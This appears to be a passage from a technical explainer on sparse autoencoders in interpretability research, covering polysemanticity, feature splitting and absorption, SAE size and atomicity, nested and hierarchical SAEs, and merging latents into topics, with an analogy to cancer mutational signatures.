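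Mencattini and colleagues compare P with the rate, R, which is the average number of active latents, and the distortion, D, which is the average squared error. Requiring a lower P can't improve the best possible R or D, because it only reduces the set of SAEs to choose from. This is true of any extra requirement, so the important question is how much R or D worsens.

They can calculate it under simplified conditions. The concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, each concept is either absent or present at a strength of 1, and each latent adds a whole concept or a sum of whole concepts. If every latent is pure and is active only when its concept is present, without duplicates, then

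D + R = average number of concepts present

Each concept that is present either activates its latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missed, which adds 1 to the squared error. A merged latent can avoid this cost. Suppose that two concepts are both present in half the inputs and both absent from the rest. The average number of concepts present is 1:

| SAE | R | D | R + D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
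| One pure latent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two pure latents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One merged latent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The merged latent has the same rate as one pure latent but no error. A pure SAE can reach zero error only by doubling the rate.

Merging can give a lower error even when two concepts sometimes occur apart, so it isn't limited to pairs that one could call a single concept with two names. If both are present in 40% of inputs and each is present alone in another 5%, a merged latent has an error of 0.10 and a pure one has an error of 0.45. When there is room for only one latent, the merged latent has the lower error whenever each concept occurs more often with the other than without it. Mencattini and colleagues derive similar conditions for three concepts and two latents.

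They stress that the cause is joint occurrence, not correlation. For example, two independent concepts that are each present in 80% of inputs have zero correlation, but occur together in 64% of inputs, and each occurs alone in 16%. A merged latent has an error of 0.32, compared with 0.80 for a pure one. This comparison depends on another of their assumptions, that the SAE has no constant term. Real SAEs usually have one, and it could supply the average amount of each concept. A pure latent would then have an error of 0.16, and a merged one could do no better.

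Assuming that concepts are at right angles also means assuming at least as many dimensions as concepts. The theory therefore excludes superposition in the vectors themselves and isolates the effect of having too few latents, or too few active at once. Assuming fixed strengths may make merging look better than it is in practice, because a latent that adds two concepts in equal amounts can't reproduce both when one is strong and the other weak. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts vary in strength and need not be at right angles.

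Their main experiment relaxed some of these assumptions. They trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, too many for all of them to be at right angles, and an average of about 0.6 concepts present at a time. They allowed between one and eight active latents and varied the strength of a penalty on impure latents. A stricter limit on rate, error or polysemanticity worsened the best achievable combination of the other two. In a smaller example with four concepts in a plane, an SAE's latents started nearly pure and became mixtures as the error fell.

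Mencattini and colleagues conclude that making SAEs purer without a loss in performance requires different training data, not a different architecture or training method. This applies only when the SAE is polysemantic and already the best possible for its rate. Better training can sometimes improve purity without reducing accuracy, as it did in the networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained.

### Testing the scores for real SAEs

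Nobody knows the true concept directions in a language model, so researchers can't compute P and use substitute scores instead. Mencattini and colleagues used their theory to test nine such scores from SAEBench, a public benchmark. If one SAE has both a lower rate and a lower error than another, they expect it to be at least as polysemantic. They measured each score's violation rate, which is how often it ranked such a pair the other way. This would be 0 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a random one. They also calculated a rank correlation across all the SAEs, which should be close to 1.

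These are some of their results for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma language model, with the violation rate followed by the correlation:

| Score | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model test of descriptions | 0.89, −0.68 | 0.99, −0.63 |
| Feature absorption | 0.48, 0.18 | 0.77, −0.23 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.41, −0.11 |
| Predicting labels from a few latents | 0.35, 0.19 | 0.71, −0.30 |

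None of the nine scores clearly passed. Feature splitting and label prediction came closest for the TopK SAEs, but all nine had negative correlations for the ReLU SAEs. The description test did worst on both measures for the TopK SAEs, although it took by far the most resources to run.

A score can fail this test without being wrong. The theory compares the purest SAEs possible within each limit, but the test compares individual trained SAEs. A well-trained SAE may have a lower rate, a lower error and purer latents than a badly trained one, and a score that ranked this pair correctly would count as a violation. Mencattini and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence that current scores are poorly aligned with polysemanticity, not as a definitive measurement. They recommend building benchmarks from data with controlled concepts, so that researchers can compare each score with P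 directly.

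## What happens to a concept when the number of factors grows?

A model with more factors can represent more concepts, but an extra factor doesn't always go to a concept that lacked one. If a film model has one factor for horror, adding another factor may leave it with one for slashers and one for ghost stories instead. In SAEs, this is called feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a broad one as the number of latents grows. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but stops activating on some examples of its concept. A horror latent might stop activating on vampire films because a narrower vampire latent activates instead.

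Split latents can still have accurate names. Absorption is harder to notice because the name "horror" would fit almost every film that anyone checked.

### Two latents for one letter

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied both problems using a concept with a definite answer, the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the model's internal vector at the word "dog". They then trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. The probes show that the vector contains the letter, and each one gives a direction to compare with the SAE's latents.

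To detect splitting, they trained further probes that could use only the k most useful latents for a letter. If allowing one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent was active on words beginning with "l" and another on words beginning with "L". Using both predicted the letter clearly better than using either alone, while adding a second latent for N made little difference. Clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.10.

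A second latent has to cover a fair share of the concept to pass this test. Suppose the first latent is active on 80% of the words beginning with L and on no other words, which gives an F1 of 0.89. If the second is active on another 10% of the L words, F1 rises by 0.06 and the pair counts as a split. If it adds only 1%, F1 rises by less than 0.01, which is too little to count.

### The missing word "short"

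In another of the SAEs, latent 6510 seemed to stand for words beginning with S and had an F1 of 0.81. When Chanin and colleagues tried it on several such words, it was active on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responded only to variants of "short", was active instead. The probe detected the S in "short", and the model could spell the word.

Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "begins with S" to the vector. Removing it hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. Removing everything in its direction except the "begins with S" part had no significant effect. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had therefore absorbed the concept "begins with S" for that word.

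They counted such cases in four steps:

1. Find the latents for a letter, including any split ones.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents is active.
3. For each word, estimate how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

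The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly recognises as beginning with the letter. The similarity threshold is so low that about one in nine random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space would pass it. The evidence for absorption therefore comes mostly from the effect on the model's answer.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. They think their measured rate is an underestimate, because it leaves out words that several latents absorb together and words on which the main latent is only weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so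 changing the original word has little effect.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Any text that contains "short" also contains a word beginning with S, so the narrow concept implies the broad one. An SAE that keeps the two concepts separate needs two active latents for "short". It needs only one if it adds the "begins with S" direction to the "short" latent and switches the "begins with S" latent off for that word. Both versions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

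Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the two concepts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Let δ be the share of the broad concept that the narrow latent absorbs, from 0 to 1. The average total activity of the two latents is

p<sub>both</sub>(2 − δ) + p<sub>broad only</sub>

where each p is the share of inputs with that combination. In their simulation, the broad concept was present in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. Without absorption, the average activity is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30. With full absorption, it is 0.25. The error is zero in both cases, so the penalty alone decides, and the trained SAE did absorb the broad concept. When all the concepts in the simulation were independent, the SAE recovered every one.

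The proof has a weakness, because it lets the narrow latent's direction grow longer as it absorbs the broad one. A longer direction needs less activity to produce the same vector, so some of the reduction in activity could come from the added length alone. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result with directions of length 1. The absorbing latent then needs an activity of √2, or 1.41, to represent "short", still less than the total of 2 for two separate latents. The average in the simulation would fall to 0.27 instead of 0.25. The paper also shows that TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on total activity, have the same problem because absorption frees one of the K places for another latent.

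Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the broad concept's strength, a single merged latent could no longer reproduce every mixture, so the broad latent supplied the remainder. Its activity was 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength, compared with 1.00 when the broad concept was alone. Absorption can occur even if the narrow concept sometimes appears without the broad one. When this was true of 5% of the narrow concept's appearances, the broad latent's activity still fell to 0.67 when both concepts were present.

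### Small SAEs are incomplete

Perhaps there is some size at which an SAE has one latent for every concept and no more. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a set of latents, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. These are the results for five of them:

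| Latents | 768 | 1,536 | 6,144 | 24,576 | 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number active | 35.2 | 39.5 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Squared error | 2.72 | 2.22 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.14 |

The error was still falling at the largest size. To find out what the additional latents contributed, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, it supplies missing information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared the latents' directions instead. A latent generally reduced the error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE.

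By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second SAE were new compared with the first. Adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. One new latent was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent was active than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

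Different random starts explain only a small part of the 43% of latents that were new. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found far fewer matches because they required one-to-one pairs that agreed in the encoder as well as the decoder.

### Large SAEs are not atomic

Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger SAEs that resembled several latents in a smaller one. This is the opposite of splitting, because the larger SAE has combined concepts. They illustrate it with three colours and three shapes:

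| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | "blue", "square" | "blue square" |
| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
| Active for each object | 2 | 1 |
| Latents that carry "blue" | 1 | 3 |

An SAE with enough latents can halve its activity by using one latent for each combination of colour and shape, even though the two are independent here. Each combined latent has a clear name, but "blue" is now 3-semic and has no latent of its own.

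To look for such combinations in practice, they factorised the loading table Y by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

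They also gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts therefore provide a lot of information about a latent, but they don't replace it. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving much of what was specific to each latent unexplained.

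Being atomic is also a stricter condition than being monosemantic. "Einstein" names one concept, even if the model represents him partly by his profession and nationality. The combined latents are a problem for anyone who wants each part to have its own dimension. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task, because they found no single size that suited every task.

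### Mutational signatures that divided

Factorisations outside neural networks behave similarly. Cancer researchers count the mutations in each tumour and sort them by which letter of DNA changed, what replaced it and which letters were on either side. With six kinds of change and four possible neighbours on each side, the resulting table has 96 columns. Factorising it produces mutational signatures, each of which ideally shows the pattern of damage from one process, such as tobacco smoke or sunlight. Researchers keep a public catalogue of these signatures, and the names of those for single-letter changes begin with SBS.

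Senkin, Moody and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic variation of mutagenic exposures in kidney cancer genomes*, analysed 962 kidney cancers from 11 countries. The existing catalogue had one signature of unknown cause, SBS40, that was common in kidney cancer. They found three signatures instead:

| New signature | Average share of mutations | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| SBS40a | about 30% | many types of cancer |
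| SBS40b | about 20% | largely kidney cancer |
| SBS40c | about 3% | largely kidney cancer |

The sum of the three closely resembles the old signature, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. All three reappeared when Senkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with different settings and subsets of the tumours. The last column is better evidence that the division is real, because it compares the signatures across types of cancer, and an arbitrary division of one process would give parts that occurred in the same types. Researchers can tell the three apart but can't name them, because none has a known cause.

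In the second case, a named concept is split across two factors. SBS22 is the signature of aristolochic acids, poisons from a family of plants, and it was present in 45 of the 64 Romanian tumours. Senkin and colleagues found another signature that was strongly correlated with it and consisted mostly of the same kind of change. They named the pair SBS22a and SBS22b, and suggest that different aristolochic acids, or different products of their breakdown in the body, may cause them. They added the two signatures together again to map exposure to the poisons in Romania and Serbia.

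*Somatic mutations distinguish melanocyte subpopulations in human skin* (2026), a study of pigment cells, likewise adds the four sunlight signatures, SBS7a to SBS7d, into one total. A concept can therefore keep its name after its factor splits, as long as someone records which factors belong to it.

Some extra factors are errors. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* (2020) extracted 67 signatures for single-letter changes across many cancer types, but classed only 49 as likely to be biological. Apart from those that had split, all but one of the earlier signatures reappeared, mostly in much the same form, with a median cosine similarity of 0.95.

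### Two senses, subtypes or a gap?

A tag may have several factors because it has several meanings. To handle this, Chen and Veloso suggest, but did not test, finding the topics with the largest losses, adding more topics that share the same anchor tag, and refitting the model.

A large loss is weak evidence that a tag has a second meaning, because when errors are summed, a common tag such as "finance" has many more chances to be wrong than a rare one such as "cardiology". The shared anchor also can't separate the meanings. Suppose one factor for American football and one for soccer each have a loading of 1 on "football". Their average also has a loading of 1, as does twice the first minus the second. A pair of such mixtures would therefore match the anchor as well as the original pair, and only the ordinary columns and the sparsity penalty could distinguish the two pairs.

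Testing whether two latents predict a tag better than one can't show whether the tag is ambiguous. Two latents for two sports would predict the tag "football" much better than one, but two latents for subtypes of horror would also predict "horror" better than one. Training a classifier for the tag on the cases of one factor and testing it on the cases of the other can help. If horror is a real category with subtypes, a classifier trained on slasher films should recognise many ghost stories. A classifier trained on American football may also recognise some soccer datasets, since both have teams and scores, so its results on soccer should be compared with its results on basketball. If it finds soccer no more often than basketball, the two sports share the word "football" but no narrower concept than team sports.

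Absorption passes this test, because the probe trained on many words beginning with S also recognised "short". What distinguishes it is that the broad latent is silent on a case that clearly belongs to it, while the narrower latent supplies the broad concept:

| Situation | Does a classifier trained on one group recognise the other? | What does the broad factor do on the narrower factor's cases? |
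|---|---|---|
| A tag with two senses | no better than it recognises a related concept | no factor fits both senses and nothing else |
| A broad concept with real subtypes | yes | it is active too, or the subtypes have replaced it everywhere |
| Absorption | yes | it is silent or weak, and removing the narrower factor removes the broad concept |

The first test needs enough cases in each group, so it would work for horror films but not for a Kaggle tag used only twice. The last column requires a model whose output we can observe after removing a factor, so a plain topic model allows only the first half of the absorption test.

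Large gaps in a broad latent's coverage can also look like subtypes. If vampire films made up 10% of horror films and a vampire latent absorbed them all, adding that latent would raise F1 by more than 0.03 in the earlier example. The test would count this as a split, even though the broad latent still existed and only missed the vampire films.

### Nested SAEs

Nested SAEs, also known as Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls, try to keep broad latents whole. In the most common kind, the latents are in a fixed order, and the SAE has to reconstruct the input several times, using only the first few latents, then a longer list, and finally all of them. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

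Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖x − x̂<sub>l</sub>‖²

where x̂<sub>l</sub> is the reconstruction from the first l groups of latents. The fashion recommender that Alfasi and colleagues studied used an SAE of this type.

Suppose that the latent for "begins with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the second. The vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1:

| "Begins with S" latent on "short" | Error with the first group | Error with both groups | Sum |
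|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE has only the error in the third column, so absorption does not increase its error. The nested SAE loses accuracy at the first step if the broad latent is inactive, because the latent that absorbed the concept isn't available yet. This does not help prevent absorption when both latents are in the same group.

Nesting reduces splitting and absorption, but Jin and colleagues note that it makes the full reconstruction less accurate. The early latents have to be useful on their own, which restricts what they can contribute to the complete set.

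Their alternative, C2R, adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs instead of one at a time. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared activities across the batch. Consider 100 words beginning with S, of which 20 are "short":

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty: total activity | 100 + 20 = 120 | 80 + 28.3 = 108.3 |
| Batch penalty: sum of square roots | √100 + √20 = 14.5 | √80 + √40 = 15.3 |

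Unlike the ordinary penalty, which favours absorption, the batch penalty favours keeping the latents separate. C2R applies the batch penalty mainly to latents with similar directions, because applying it to every pair would push unrelated concepts together. The proof that it discourages absorption assumes that the broad concept is common enough relative to the narrow one. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs in their SAEs, and report less splitting and absorption without a loss of accuracy.

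### Do the latents form a hierarchy?

If broad and narrow latents can exist together, a concept can keep its factor when its subtypes gain their own. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this for images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*. They linked a broad latent to a narrow one if the broad latent was usually active when the narrow one was. They used 500,000 images to find the links and another 500,000 to evaluate them.

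In a good hierarchy, the narrow latent should be more specific, and latents under the same parent should resemble each other. A broad latent should also be at least as active as its subtypes on average, and should become more active when they do. These are the hierarchies they found in SAEs trained on the image model CLIP, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Broad latents with subtypes | Greatest number of levels | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
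|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Nested by number of latents | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested by number active | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Fixed two-level tree | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |

The third SAE applies nesting differently. It has to reconstruct the image with a few active latents and then with more, but any latent can be among the first few. It was the only one with many latents below the second level. In one example, a latent for birds had one for chickens beneath it, which had latents for roosters, hens and eggs beneath it.

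Building a tree into the SAE guarantees a hierarchical structure, but the latents' meanings may not follow it. In the fixed tree, the latents meant to be narrower were often more general than their parents or had no clear interpretation. The ordinary TopK SAE formed more sensible groups of related latents, but its broad latents were seldom active together with their subtypes.

Even the nested SAEs had what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. When a broad latent and its subtype were both active, the broad one tended to be weaker when the subtype was stronger. This resembles the partial absorption in the simulation. Someone who checked only whether the broad latent was active would miss this weakening, but it would distort any comparison of how strongly two images show the broad concept. Their method also probably understates complete absorption, because it can't link a broad latent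 to a subtype if the two are never active together.

Two latents can be active together without being related in meaning. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was active whenever any of three narrower latents was. Two of these were for particular kinds of time expression, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican". The time latent was only weakly active on those words, but that was enough for it to count as the third latent's parent. Another latent was active on about 20% of all words and had no apparent meaning, yet it qualified as the parent of most narrower latents.

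Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the true direction of the narrower concept, then measure its similarity to the directions of both latents. The score is the lower of the two similarities, so a pair scores well only if both latents help reconstruct the narrower concept. The political latent scored much lower than the two for time. They also built an SAE that combines this idea with a tree whose links can change during training. It found substantially more valid pairs than the nested SAEs, and avoided splitting and absorption about as well or better.

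This condition still can't detect an ambiguity that the model has learned. In CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a latent for "pool" with subtypes for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned to represent swimming pools and billiard tables similarly because captions use the word "pool" for both, so a similarity test within CLIP might well accept the group. Comparing the images in a model trained without text would be a better check, since a swimming pool and a billiard table don't look much alike.

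### Merging latents into topics

Researchers can also train a long list of latents and combine them afterwards. Girrbach and Akata, who derived the SAE's training objective from a topic model, treat latents as "topic atoms" and build larger topics in three steps:

1. Learn a list of word probabilities for each latent from the documents in which it is active, with a separate background list for common words.
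2. Average the vectors of each latent's words, weighted by probability, and group latents whose averages are close together.
3. Combine the word lists in each group, giving more weight to the latents that are more active overall.

The number of topics can then change without retraining the SAE. They tested this on five collections of text, using SAEs with 3,072 latents. A language model took a word intrusion test with five of a topic's top 20 words and one intruder. These are the percentages it got right, compared with about 17% for guessing:

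| Number of topics | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged SAE latents | 54 | 51 | 47 | 44 | 40 |
| Best of eight other topic models | 45 | 38 | 38 | 33 | 32 |

The merged topics were the most coherent at every size. Scores fell as the number of topics grew, although this could partly be due to the test. With 500 topics, the intruder is more likely to come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot.

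Merging can undo splitting, much as adding up SBS7a through SBS7d gives a single measure of sun damage. It can also fill the gaps left by absorption, because a topic is active whenever any latent in its group is. A horror topic would cover vampire films again if the vampire latent joined its group. But the method groups latents by the meanings of their words, so the latent for "short" would probably join others about length or height, and the concept "begins with S" would still not cover that word.
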